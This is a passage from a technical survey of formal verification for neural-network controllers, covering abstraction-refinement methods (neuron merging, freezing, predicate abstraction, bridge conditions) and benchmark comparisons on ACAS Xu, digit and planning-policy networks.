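When Wu and colleagues did this work, leading verifiers bounded each sigmoid once and could not refine the result. In the 2021 verification competition, α,β-CROWN solved 29 of 35 sigmoid problems and did not use its full five minutes on any of the 35, which suggests that it had no further steps to run. Running Wu and colleagues' refinement on the remaining problems solved one more.

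Branch and bound can now continue in such cases by splitting the range of a smooth neuron's input. In the example with x between 0 and 4, a split at 2 produces the same two secants as the lemma. It also tightens the upper bound on each half, and the verifier can pass the narrower range to later layers. A lemma improves the bound on only one side of the curve, but the solver can keep it without committing to a branch.

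The choice of branching point matters more for a smooth activation than for a ReLU, where 0 is the only sensible one. With a split at 2, the largest gap between the curve and its lower bound is about 0.041, on the left half. A split at 1.75 reduces the largest gap to 0.030. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes a way to find good points in advance. For each nonlinear function in a network, the verifier optimises the branching points for many possible input ranges and saves them in a table. During verification, it looks up the closest range and uses the stored point, or tries the middle if the table has no valid one. Building the table takes negligible time overall, because it is built once per network and can be reused for any number of queries.

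Wu and colleagues' counterexample-guided refinement bends the bound where the solver produced a false value, while the points in the table depend only on the function and its range. A point from the table gives a tight bound overall, but it may not exclude the current false solution.

Ladner and Althoff refine without splitting. Their method estimates how strongly each neuron's approximation error affects the output, then approximates the most influential neurons more precisely until the proof succeeds or the method reaches its round limit. They developed it because linear approximations are often too loose, while nonlinear ones quickly become infeasible in deep networks.

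IC3 sends many similar queries, so it would also benefit from a verifier that could reuse work between queries. *Marabou 2.0* listed this as a planned feature in 2024, along with support for more kinds of nonlinear constraints.

### Errors across layers

In a deep network, each layer passes its approximation errors on to the next. The first secant in the example was up to 0.14 below the sigmoid. If the next layer multiplies this output by a weight of 10, the next neuron's input is uncertain by 1.4. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, so this can add up to 0.35 to the error from the neuron's own bounds. A weight below 4 would shrink the error, but a neuron adds up the errors of all its inputs, so one hundred inputs with weights of 0.1 can have the same effect as one with a weight of 10.

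A wider input range also makes the lines for the next neuron looser. More lemmas at that neuron cannot fully correct this, because its output may be right for an input that is itself wrong. The solver has to improve the earlier layers too, and each bent lemma there adds a case distinction. On one neuron, k bends divide the range into only k + 1 intervals, but the cases from different neurons multiply. The first 30 lemmas can therefore create 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion.

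Depth does not always make refinement less useful, however. In the comparison with PRIMA, the nine-layer network gained the most, from 57 to 96 verified images. Looser initial bounds leave more for refinement to recover, as long as the solver can handle the extra cases. Four networks are too few to show how far this pattern extends.

A closed loop adds depth because checking k steps at once sends the state through k copies of the network, with the plant in between, so errors from the first copy affect all the later ones. IC3's one-step queries avoid this. Lemmas about activations are also easy to reuse in IC3. Each concerns a single neuron at a single step, so the method can add it to the transition formula without the translation problem that affected monotonicity lemmas. All sigmoid neurons compute the same function, so a lemma found for one is true of the others, provided it states the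 range of inputs for which it holds.

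## Does it help to shrink the network and restore it on demand?

Refining activations keeps every neuron and adds case distinctions until the proof succeeds. The opposite approach keeps the ReLUs exact but merges neurons, so the solver starts with a much smaller network. If that network produces a false counterexample, the method splits some of the merged neurons again. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) introduced this approach for ReLU networks. Later papers call its tool CEGAR-NN, with CEGAR short for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

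The tool proves claims of the form "the output y never exceeds c". It merges neurons so that the small network's output is at least as large as the original's for every input, so if the small network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's. Claims about several outputs can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. For example, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) is positive exactly when y₂ is greater than at least one of y₁ and y₃.

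### Sorting the neurons

Before merging neurons, the method must determine whether raising each neuron's value raises or lowers the output, working backwards from the output. A neuron raises the output if it has a positive weight to a neuron that raises the output, or a negative weight to one that lowers it. If the signs are reversed, it lowers the output.

Many neurons raise the network's output through some connections and lower it through others. The method replaces each such neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights and divides the outgoing connections between them, so the network still computes the same function. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 to neurons that raise the output, and weight 4 to a neuron that lowers it. The copy that raises the output keeps the weight 2, and the copy that lowers it keeps −1 and 4.

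Elboher and colleagues also separate neurons by the sign of their outgoing weights, so one neuron can become four. Liu, Xing and colleagues showed in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) that separating neurons by direction alone is enough, so one neuron becomes at most two.

### Merging

The following example adapts one from Elboher and colleagues. A layer has two inputs, p and q, which are never negative, and three neurons that all push the output up:

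y = 5·ReLU(p − 2q) + 3·ReLU(4p − q) + 4·ReLU(2p − 3q).

The merged neuron takes the largest incoming weight for each input, 4 for p and −1 for q. Its outgoing weight is the sum of the three old ones:

ȳ = 12·ReLU(4p − q).

Because p and q are not negative, 4p − q is at least as large as each of the three original sums, so ȳ is at least as large as y. For example, at p = 1 and q = 0, the original network outputs 25 and the merged network outputs 48. For neurons that push the output down, the method uses the smallest incoming weights instead. This makes the merged neuron's value too low, which again makes the output too high. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

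The argument requires nonnegative inputs. Layers after the first hidden layer always meet this condition because their inputs come from ReLUs, but a controller's own inputs can be negative. In the one-variable loop, u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and merging the weights 1 and −1 would give 2·ReLU(x). At x = −1 this is 0, while the real action is 1, so the merged network is not an upper bound.

Measuring the input from the bottom of its range solves the problem. With s = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2, the neurons become ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(1 − s), and the merged network is 2·ReLU(s + 1). This is a valid upper bound, but it reaches 6, whereas the triangle relaxation gave the exact maximum of 1. The bound is loose because merging loses the information that the two neurons respond to opposite changes in x.

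A mistake in the merging step would invalidate the whole proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) therefore proposes a way to generate a formal proof that the abstraction is sound, alongside a separate proof about the abstract network.

### Restoring neurons

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 40 when p and q lie between 0 and 1. The merged network outputs 48 at p = 1 and q = 0, but the original outputs 25, so the counterexample is false. Elboher and colleagues decide which neuron to separate by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much merging changed one of the neuron's incoming weights, and the second is how far the neuron's value at the counterexample is from the merged neuron's value.

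| Original neuron | Its value | Merged neuron's value | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(p − 2q) | 1 | 4 | 3 · 3 = 9 |
| ReLU(4p − q) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ReLU(2p − 3q) | 2 | 4 | 2 · 2 = 4 |

Separating the first neuron gives 5·ReLU(p − 2q) + 7·ReLU(4p − q). This is at most 33, which proves the claim with two neurons instead of three. That bound is too high to prove y ≤ 30, however, and the next split restores the original layer. The solver would then have checked three networks when the last one alone would have been enough.

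The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because all merging happens at the start, each refinement undoes part of it, and a finite network allows only finitely many splits. In the worst case, the method restores every neuron, which rules out false counterexamples but means the earlier queries were wasted. CEGAR-NN can then end up with a network larger than the original, because the fully restored network still contains the extra copies and can have four times as many hidden neurons.

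Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, also say that their scheme is useful only if it finishes before restoring the original network. It disconnects some neurons from their inputs and lets them take any value in a computed range. This reduced the running time of the verifier Marabou by 15.7% on average for image networks. They expect it to remove very few neurons from fully connected networks, which include the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

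### First results on collision avoidance

Elboher and colleagues added merging to Marabou and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 20 hours per query. They used 90 queries about the system's own safety properties and 900 about robustness, which ask whether a small change to the input can change the advisory. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved:

| Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou | Median time, with merging |
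|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety properties (90) | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Robustness (900) | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging was many times faster when a small network was enough. On the robustness queries, though, it solved 88 fewer than Marabou alone. A safety proof requires every query to be answered, so Marabou alone would have been the better choice there.

In the comparison on safety properties, Marabou settled the queries on networks that averaged 385 neurons, more than the 310 in each original, and was still faster than on the originals, so the number of neurons does not explain these results. Elboher and colleagues suggest that Marabou was faster because many of the original neurons stayed merged. Merging as far as possible at the start was almost always faster than stopping early, although they had expected stopping early to avoid some refinement.

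### Freezing neurons

Merging two neurons is inaccurate when their weights are very different. NARv, the tool by Liu, Xing and colleagues, can instead freeze a neuron, replacing it with its highest possible value if it pushes the output up, or its lowest if it pushes the output down. Because this value is constant, the next layer can absorb it, and the neuron disappears from the network. In one of their examples, the original network outputs 5, merging two neurons raises this to 15, and freezing one raises it only to 7.

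Refinement becomes more complicated because undoing these operations in the wrong order can produce a network that no longer bounds the original. NARv therefore records which operations depend on which.

The group tested NARv with Marabou on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They used 25 images for each size of pixel change and allowed ten hours per problem:

| Largest pixel change | Solved by Marabou | Solved with NARv | Mean time, Marabou | Mean time, with NARv |
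|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 60 s | 100 s |
| 0.03 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 s | 972 s |
| 0.04 | 15 | 25 | 17,063 s | 2,458 s |
| 0.05 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 s | 8,057 s |

The extra work slows verification on easy problems but helps on hard ones. For the collision-avoidance networks, the group compared NARv only with CEGAR-NN, which took about 13 to 28 times as long. CEGAR-NN's final networks had 684 to 887 hidden neurons on average, more than twice the original 300, while NARv's had 210 to 271. This shows that NARv avoids most of CEGAR-NN's overhead, but not that it helps on these networks, because the group didn't report a run of Marabou alone.

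### Changing the claim as well

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the claim along with the network. If the merged network's output is always at least d higher than the original's, proving that the merged output never exceeds c + d is enough to show that the original output never exceeds c.

In their example, the network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, so its output lies between 680 and 714. The claim to verify is that the output never exceeds 800. Merging the two ReLUs gives 7·ReLU(10x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470. The merged network therefore exceeds the limit of 800, and the only possible refinement restores the full network. But its output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original's, so the limit for the merged network can be raised by 686 to 1,486, which it satisfies.

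The tool CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries on collision-avoidance and digit networks, while CEGAR-NN finished 1,618. CEGARETTE finished 851 queries on the collision-avoidance networks alone, and CEGAR-NN finished 397.

These numbers are weaker evidence about merging than they seem. To find d, CEGARETTE computes an upper bound on the original network's output, and in the example this bound, 714, already proves the claim. The same is true in general. Let U be the upper bound on the original output and L the lower bound on the merged output. The new limit is c + L − U. The merged output is never below L, so it can stay within this limit only if U ≤ c, in which case the bound on the original network already proves the claim.

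The improvement over CEGAR-NN therefore probably comes from computing bounds on the original network, which verifiers such as Marabou do anyway. Cohen and colleagues did not compare CEGARETTE with Marabou alone.

### Savings of 12 to 19 percent

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the most informative comparison with current verifiers. Its tool, ARVerifier, merges neurons that have similar ranges, similar incoming weights and similar values on a set of sample inputs. The samples come from an adversarial attack, which searches for inputs that come close to violating the claim.

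Across 336 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each, ARVerifier reduced the total time by 11.6% for α,β-CROWN, 18.7% for Verinet and 12.2% for Marabou. The mean times per problem show where the savings came from:

| Verifier | Collision avoidance | Digits, six layers, change of 0.02 | Digits, six layers, change of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7.9 s | 77.0 s | 941 s |
| with ARVerifier | 9.5 s | 51.8 s | 838 s |
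| Verinet | 6.2 s | 290 s | 1,094 s |
| with ARVerifier | 10.8 s | 176 s | 845 s |
| Marabou | 147 s | 997 s | 1,594 s |
| with ARVerifier | 126 s | 884 s | 1,454 s |

On the collision-avoidance networks, the only controllers in the test, ARVerifier slowed α,β-CROWN by 21% and Verinet by 75%. It sped up only Marabou, which was much slower to begin with. The overall savings come mainly from hard image problems. Two groups of 25 such problems account for 91% of α,β-CROWN's total time.

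ARVerifier removes few neurons. After the initial merging, the collision-avoidance networks had 267 hidden neurons on average instead of 300, and the six-layer digit networks had about 1,480 instead of 1,536. The preparation can double the number of neurons, so most of the merging only reverses that growth. Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a method that removed a large share of them would probably save far more than a fifth of the time.

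Removing neurons may also leave the difficult part of the problem in place. Queries are slow when many neurons have an undecided phase, and merging neurons can make phases harder to decide by changing the incoming weights. A 12% saving is useful on a long list of image problems, but it barely changes which problems are feasible. α,β-CROWN solved 316 of the 336 problems alone and 323 with ARVerifier.

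### Exact only where the counterexample requires it

Link (2025), in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, keeps the whole network and uses the counterexample to decide where to analyse it exactly. The method uses star sets. A star set describes all the values a layer can produce as a centre plus combinations of fixed directions, with constraints on how far each direction can extend. An exact analysis splits the set in two at every ReLU with an undecided phase, so the number of sets can double each time. An approximate analysis keeps a single, larger set.

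Link's method starts with the approximate analysis. If the final set contains an unsafe output, the method traces it back to the step that introduced it and makes that step exact. An earlier method made the first approximate step exact, whether or not that step had caused the problem. Link's method can be faster than a fully exact analysis, but in the worst case it also has to make every step exact.

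Li and colleagues' work on counterexample-guided branching gives more detailed evidence of how a false counterexample can help. When they measured each neuron's influence on the output of the real network instead of the relaxed one, the mean number of cases for the CIFAR-10 Deep network rose from 8 to 310,939. One reason is that an inactive neuron has no influence in the real network, even if its triangle relaxation contributes to the false counterexample.

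The rule also ignores errors at the lower edge of the triangle, because α,β-CROWN can adjust that edge without splitting. On the problems that both versions solved, counting errors at both edges raised the average number of cases from 578 to 43,855 for the Base network and from 227 to 1,334 for the Wide one.

A rule that tries out several splits before choosing one takes more computation per split, but it still needed fewer cases on all four benchmarks and less time on three. Using the false counterexample to choose where to refine therefore takes little computation, but it isn't the best method available.

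### From one query to an invariant

Each of these tools checks one query about one pass through the network. In a closed loop, the action also enters the plant's equations, where an upper bound may not be enough. For example, the proof for the one-variable loop needs both u ≤ 1 and u ≥ 0. A second merged network could supply the lower bound, and the one-step check could allow any action between the two networks' outputs. This would be sound for any plant, but it would help only if the two merged networks together were easier to handle than the original.

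Merging may have one advantage inside IC3. A merge that depends only on the weights is valid for every non-negative input, so IC3 could use the same small network in thousands of queries and keep every split it had made. Frozen neurons and triangles are harder to reuse because they depend on the range of states in the query. However, merging without regard to the range of inputs is less precise, and Liu, Dong and colleagues give this as one reason for CEGAR-NN's poor results. None of these papers tests merging inside a model checker.

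Even fully restoring the network does not produce an invariant. Suppose the safety limit in the one-variable loop were |x| ≤ 2 instead of |x| ≤ 1. The loop would still be safe, because it starts within 1/2 of zero. But from x = 2 the controller outputs 2 and the next state is 4, so |x| ≤ 2 fails the one-step check even with the exact network, and further splitting cannot change that. The proof needs a stronger condition, such as |x| ≤ 1, and finding it requires new predicates on the state.

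## What happened when a general model checker was run on neural policies?

nuXmv, the model checker into which Cimatti and colleagues built incremental linearisation, has several engines that search for predicates automatically. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, ran it on 27 systems controlled by neural networks and compared it with a tool of their own. nuXmv found violations in six of the systems but proved none of them safe. The other tool found the same six violations and proved 14 systems safe.

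### The policies and the problems

Each network in this experiment chooses from a short list of actions instead of outputting a number such as a steering angle. Planning researchers call such a controller a policy. The network scores every action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. All the networks have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLU neurons each, so even the largest has fewer than half as many neurons as a collision-avoidance network.

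The policies control three kinds of planning problem:

- **Blocksworld.** The policy stacks four, six or eight blocks. A state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table.
- **8-puzzle.** The policy slides numbered tiles on a small board, and certain tile positions are unsafe.
- **Transport.** A truck carries packages over a bridge, and it must not be too heavily loaded while crossing.

In the first two, a move can fail, which raises a cost variable for that block or tile. Only some policies take these costs into account. A proof has to cover every pattern of failures from every permitted start state.

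All variables are integers with fixed ranges, so each system has finitely many states, but usually far too many to list. An earlier study of these problems, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), tried enumerating the reachable states. The program ran out of memory on the 8-puzzle, on Transport, and on the problems with six or eight blocks.

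### Results

nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, so Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann wrote each network as constraints in its input language, with one choice between two cases per neuron. They tried six of its engines, with 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per run:

| Method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Their own tool | 14 | 6 |
| nuXmv, growing subsets of the variables | 0 | 6 |
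| nuXmv, simple bounded checking | 0 | 6 |
| nuXmv, bounded checking | 0 | 5 |
| nuXmv, implicit abstraction with k-induction | 0 | 1 |
| nuXmv, IC3 | 0 | 0 |
| nuXmv, explicit predicate abstraction | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary bounded checking cannot prove safety, but the other five engines can in principle. IC3 did not finish on any policy, safe or unsafe. The paper does not state which variant of IC3 ran, and the 2012 description it cites predates the version with implicit abstraction, so it is unclear whether this was the same search that incremental linearisation uses.

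nuXmv was more competitive at finding violations. The table gives the times for the six unsafe policies, with the number of neurons per layer in brackets:

| Policy | Steps to violation | Their own tool | Bounded checking | Simple bounded checking | Growing subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignores costs (16) | 2 | 281 s | 17 s | 38 s | 27 s |
| 8 blocks, uses costs (16) | 2 | 169 s | 11 s | 8 s | 25 s |
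| 8-puzzle, uses costs (16) | 4 | 8,039 s | 4,610 s | 811 s | 2,741 s |
| Transport (16) | 1 | 1.3 s | 246 s | 2,283 s | 2,194 s |
| Transport (32) | 1 | 64 s | 1,500 s | 38,549 s | 43,190 s |
| Transport (64) | 1 | 1.4 s | – | 16 s | 112 s |

nuXmv's best engine was about 10 to 22 times faster than the specialised tool on the first three policies, but 11 to 189 times slower on Transport. All six violations occur within four steps, so bounded checking needed only a few copies of the network to find them.

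Some of the 14 safety proofs depend on how the experiment treated actions that the current state does not allow. A policy could choose such an action, which stopped the run, and a stopped run can never become unsafe. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, later restricted the same policies to allowed actions. Both of the 8-puzzle policies among the 14 were then found to be unsafe. Of the 12 Blocksworld policies, eight were still proved safe, and the tool ran out of time or memory on the other four.

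### Keeping only the steps that the policy can take

The specialised tool also uses predicate abstraction, but it handles the network separately. Ordinary predicate abstraction includes an abstract step if any real step matches it. The 2022 study introduced policy predicate abstraction, which also requires the network to choose that action in the real state where the step begins.

In an example from that study, x and y are integers between 0 and 5, an action lowers x by 1 whenever x ≥ y, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. Ordinary abstraction includes a step from "true" to "false", because the action leads from x = y = 1 to x = 0 and y = 1. If the network chooses this action only when x ≥ y + 1, then x ≥ y still holds afterwards, so policy predicate abstraction leaves this step out.

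The tool explores the abstract states one step at a time, starting from the initial ones. To decide whether to include a step, it runs up to three tests:

1. **Without the network.** The general solver Z3 checks whether the action can lead from the first abstract state to the second at all. This is quick and rules out many steps.
2. **With the network, but without whole numbers.** The network verifier Marabou looks for a suitable state in which the variables may be fractions. If there is none, the tool leaves the step out.
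3. **With whole numbers.** If Marabou returns a fraction such as x = 2.5, the tool splits the query into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and runs Marabou on each part. It continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules out every part.

The second test relaxes only the state variables. The ReLUs stay exact, and each query contains one copy of the network.

Marabou was essential for the network queries. When Vinzent and colleagues sent the exact queries directly to Z3 in 2022, the tool could build the abstraction in only a few cases.

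In that study the researchers supplied the predicates by hand, which let them measure how the number of predicates affects running time. Adding predicates makes each abstract state cover a smaller region, which speeds up each network query but creates far more abstract states to explore. The fastest runs typically used an intermediate number. With larger sets of predicates, the tool was sometimes faster than ordinary predicate abstraction, which does not involve the network, because a fixed policy reaches far fewer states than a system in which any action is possible.

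### False traces from the plant and from the policy

The 2023 tool starts with no predicates and finds its own. When it finds an abstract trace to an unsafe state, it first tests whether the plant allows that sequence of actions, and then whether the policy would choose those actions.

A small system shows both kinds of refinement. Let x be a non-negative integer that starts at 0, and let the system be unsafe if x ≥ 7. The network can either add 3 to x or wait, and it adds 3 only when x ≤ 4. The real run is 0, 3, 6, and then x stays at 6 forever. With the single predicate x ≥ 7, refinement goes as follows:

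1. In the abstraction, one addition is enough to reach an unsafe state, because 4 and 0 are in the same abstract state and 4 + 3 = 7. In the real plant, one addition to 0 gives only 3. The tool therefore works backwards from the unsafe condition. For x to be at least 7 after an addition, it must be at least 4 before it, so the new predicate is x ≥ 4.
2. The abstraction now needs two additions. In the real plant these lead from 0 to 6, which is still safe. Working back one more step gives the predicate x ≥ 1.
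3. The abstraction now needs three additions, and the plant allows them: 0, 3, 6, 9. But when the tool runs the network at 6, the network waits. The abstraction allowed the last addition because the network does add 3 at x = 4, which is in the same abstract state as 6. The tool separates the two with the predicate x ≥ 5, and working back one step gives x ≥ 2.

The only reachable abstract states are now x = 0, 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 5 ≤ x ≤ 6. The network always waits when 5 ≤ x ≤ 6, so the system is safe.

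Vinzent and colleagues call the rule in the third step witness splitting, because the state x = 4 is the witness that made the abstract step possible. With several variables, the rule adds a threshold for each variable in which the witness and the failing state differ. They also tried a more aggressive rule that separates the failing state from all others, which in the example would use the thresholds x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 7. This rule was often faster on small problems but solved only 17 of the 27 policies, while witness splitting solved 20.

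The tool tests only one real run for each abstract trace. If that run is not a violation, another run along the same trace could still be one. Ruling this out immediately would take a query with a copy of the network for every step, so the tool refines the abstraction and continues. Because these systems are finite and every refinement separates at least two merged states, the tool eventually either finds a real violation or proves the system safe.

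The search order also matters. The tool first explores abstract states that agree with the unsafe condition on as many predicates as possible, which helps it find abstract violations early. Without this ordering, it solved 13 policies instead of 20.

### What the comparison measures

The planning problems contain only linear updates, such as adding 1 to a cost, and ReLU networks add no products of variables, so nuXmv had no use for incremental linearisation. The experiment therefore tests how well nuXmv's engines handle ReLU choices and find predicates when everything else is linear. Neither this experiment nor the group's later ones run incremental linearisation on a loop with both a neural controller and a nonlinear plant, so they provide no direct evidence of how the complete method would perform on such a loop.

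Even for linear plants, the results don't show whether nuXmv failed because its queries were too slow or because it found unsuitable predicates. Slow queries alone could explain the failure. In 2022, Z3 usually failed even with predicates chosen by hand and only one copy of the network per query. Bounded checking with Z3 covered at most seven steps in 12 hours on these problems, and none for the largest networks on the 8-puzzle and Transport. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, added a form of k-induction to that bounded checker and ran it on the same 27 policies. The extended checker also proved none of them safe.

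Running nuXmv's search with Marabou as its solver would help separate the two explanations, but these experiments don't include that combination. The closest substitute is an experiment in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained sets of decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, to imitate neural policies. Each tree compares single variables with fixed thresholds, for example whether x < 3, and the trees' results add up to a score for each action. The researchers replaced Marabou with a solver for trees and again compared their tool with nuXmv.

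This time nuXmv was competitive. Jain and colleagues describe the two approaches as highly complementary, although theirs was often better and nuXmv's explicit predicate abstraction still solved nothing. So nuXmv's general approach can work on simpler learned policies such as trees. But trees make both tasks easier, because their queries are simpler and their decisions change only at thresholds on single variables.

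Jain and colleagues also applied policy predicate abstraction to a robot with real-valued state variables, using both neural and tree policies. They checked whether the robot ever drives into a wall a given number of steps ahead. The method needed no changes, but the robot's updates were still linear or simple ranges.

### Why a network is hard to describe with predicates

Even if the network queries were fast, nuXmv would still need predicates that describe the network's decision boundary, which is where the network switches from one action to another.

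As long as no neuron changes phase, each action's score is a linear function of the state, so the boundary between two actions is flat. When a neuron changes phase, the slopes can change and the boundary can bend, so even a small network can have a boundary made of many flat pieces. Refuting a false trace only requires explaining why the network did not take a particular action at a particular point. The resulting predicate may describe just one piece of the boundary, and the next false trace can pass through a neighbouring piece.

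The pieces are also usually oblique, which means they depend on several variables at once. Suppose x and y are integers from 0 to 5 and a network chooses some action exactly when x ≥ y. The single predicate x ≥ y captures this. If each predicate could only compare one variable with a constant, we would need all ten thresholds from x ≥ 1 to x ≥ 5 and from y ≥ 1 to y ≥ 5. For example, only x ≥ 3 separates the state (3, 3), where the network chooses the action, from (2, 3), where it does not. Every state would then be its own abstract state, so the abstraction would no longer simplify anything.

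Interpolation, which IC3 with implicit abstraction uses to find predicates, can produce oblique predicates. But it has to derive them from the network's weights, and most of the policy's decision boundary may have nothing to do with safety, because training places it where it earns the most reward. For example, the order in which a policy moves two blocks may not affect how many blocks end up on the table, but a false trace that depends on that order can still lead to new predicates.

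Vinzent and Hoffmann explain that they avoided exact predicates, which would state that the network chooses a given action in the current state. Deciding an abstract step requires the value of every predicate before and after the step, so each exact predicate adds another copy of the network to the query. They use thresholds because these keep the queries small enough for Marabou.

How well thresholds work depends on the problem. In the 12 Blocksworld proofs, the tool needed between 10% and 44% of all possible thresholds. For the two 8-puzzle policies it needed 90% and 93%, so the abstraction distinguished almost every value of every variable. Each 8-puzzle proof took more than 11 hours.

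Across the 14 safety proofs, the policy caused 81 of the 329 refinements and the plant caused the rest. The researchers expected the plant to cause most of them, because the tool starts without any predicates and first has to build a basic description of the problem.

### Fitting the predicates to the policy

Witness splitting can add thresholds for variables that don't affect the network's decision. Suppose the witness is x = 4, y = 2 and the failing state is x = 6, y = 5. The rule adds thresholds for both variables, even if y has no effect on the decision.

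Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to add thresholds only for variables that affect the network's choice of action. Their method starts at the witness and lets a group of variables move part of the way towards the failing state. Marabou then checks whether any such change could alter the network's choice. If not, the group is irrelevant. The method makes this group as large as it can, one variable at a time, and adds thresholds only for the remaining variables. A binary search finds the smallest distance at which any variable matters. The researchers also tried moving the threshold away from the witness, either to the midpoint between the two states or to the distance the search found.

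They tested seven variants on 18 Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies, with ten runs per variant and policy, because the result depends on which solutions the solvers happen to return. At least one variant solved 16 of the policies:

| How the variant chooses variables | Policies on which it was fastest |
|---|---|
| Marabou identifies the relevant ones | 7 |
| All that differ | 5 |
| Only the one with the most effect on the scores | 3 |
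| At random | 1 |

On nine of the 16 policies, every variant, including the random one, had an average time of the same order of magnitude as the best. The times also varied widely between runs of the same variant.

The method added fewer predicates in response to the policy, but not fewer in total. For one policy with eight blocks, the policy-related refinements added 11 predicates on average instead of 27, but the plant-related refinements added more, so the total stayed at 62. The number of refinements rose from 36 to 52. The proof may need about 62 thresholds regardless of which rule finds them. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show a clear difference between the rules.

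Jin, Tian and colleagues avoid the problem in *Trainify* by training the network on abstract states instead of exact ones and using counterexamples to refine the abstraction. The network takes the same action throughout each abstract state, so its decision boundary follows the predicates by construction. This requires control over the training, so it cannot help verify an existing network.

### Actions with random outcomes

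When a policy's actions have random outcomes, a violation may be possible but very unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to compute bounds on the probability of a violation. The bounds are for the worst permitted start state and, where the model allows several possibilities without giving their probabilities, the worst of these.

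A counterexample is now a set of traces whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted limit, so it can also be false when every trace in it is real. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the abstraction contains two traces to unsafe states, each with probability 0.3. If the traces begin in different start states, no single start state has a 0.6 chance of failure. The tool then adds thresholds that separate the two start states.

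The researchers adapted the planning problems so that random events, such as blocks falling onto the table, threaten safety. They tested 32 combinations of problem, network and rule about disallowed actions, again with 12 hours and 4 GB each. The tool finished 16 of them. In ten of these, the chance of failure was at least 95%. In the other six, the upper and lower bounds on the chance of failure were at most 0.04 apart, for example 0.17 and 0.19 for a four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer. In 13 of the 16 unfinished cases, the upper bound was still 1, so the tool had not ruled out certain failure.

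The large number of traces was often the problem. In eight cases, the tool collected more than 10,000 traces for a single counterexample, and six of these cases did not finish.

Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the policies for five general probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved any of the cases. It solved one in 180 seconds, while the specialised tool took less than 80. Several of the checkers, including Storm, do not support real-valued variables, so the researchers had to approximate the network's values with limited precision. The probabilistic version of the specialised method still requires integer state variables, and the researchers leave continuous states to future work.

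## Can the network and the plant be checked separately?

nuXmv received each neural policy and its planning problem as a single formula, and it proved none of them safe. But the two parts of a closed loop suit different tools. SMT solvers can express the whole one-step check for a candidate invariant, but they become very slow when the formula contains a network. Network verifiers handle the network quickly, but most of them could not express the plant when Zhou and Tripakis tried to use them for this purpose in 2023.

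One attempt encoded the plant as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. This failed because an update such as x' = x + 0.1a adds a network input, x, to a multiple of a network output, a, and the verifiers did not support arithmetic that mixes the two. A second attempt encoded the plant as extra layers of the network, but the verifiers supported too few operations for that. A noisy plant adds another problem, because the same state and action can lead to several next states, while a network computes only one output.

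### A condition between the network and the plant

Zhou and Tripakis therefore divide the one-step check in two. They introduce a condition on the state and the action, which they call a bridge, and check two implications:

1. If a state satisfies the candidate invariant and the network outputs action a there, the state and a satisfy the bridge.
2. If a state and an action satisfy the bridge, every next state that the plant allows satisfies the candidate.

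Together these two conditions imply that every step of the closed loop preserves the candidate. A network verifier can check the first because it does not involve the plant, and an SMT solver can check the second because it does not involve the network. The bridge is thus an abstraction of the network.

The simplest bridge would restrict only the network's output, but this can be too weak. Zhou and Tripakis show why with a counter s that should run through 0, 1, 2, 3 and then start again at 0. The plant resets s to 0 if the network's output is at least 0, and otherwise adds 1. Suppose the network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 1 when s is 3. Then 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is an inductive invariant. But the strongest true condition on the output alone is that it is −1 or 1. This allows an output of −1 at s = 3, which would move the plant to s = 4 and violate the invariant.

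The bridge has to record which output belongs to which state, so here it must state that either 0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and the output is −1, or s = 3 and the output is 1. If the candidate is inductive, such a bridge always exists, because the candidate together with the full formula for the network is one. That bridge is useless, since the second check would then be the original problem. The aim is to find a bridge much simpler than the network.

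### Building the bridge by splitting

The algorithm builds the bridge from regions of the state space, each with its own bounds on the action. It keeps a list of regions to check, which at first contains only the candidate itself, and repeats these steps:

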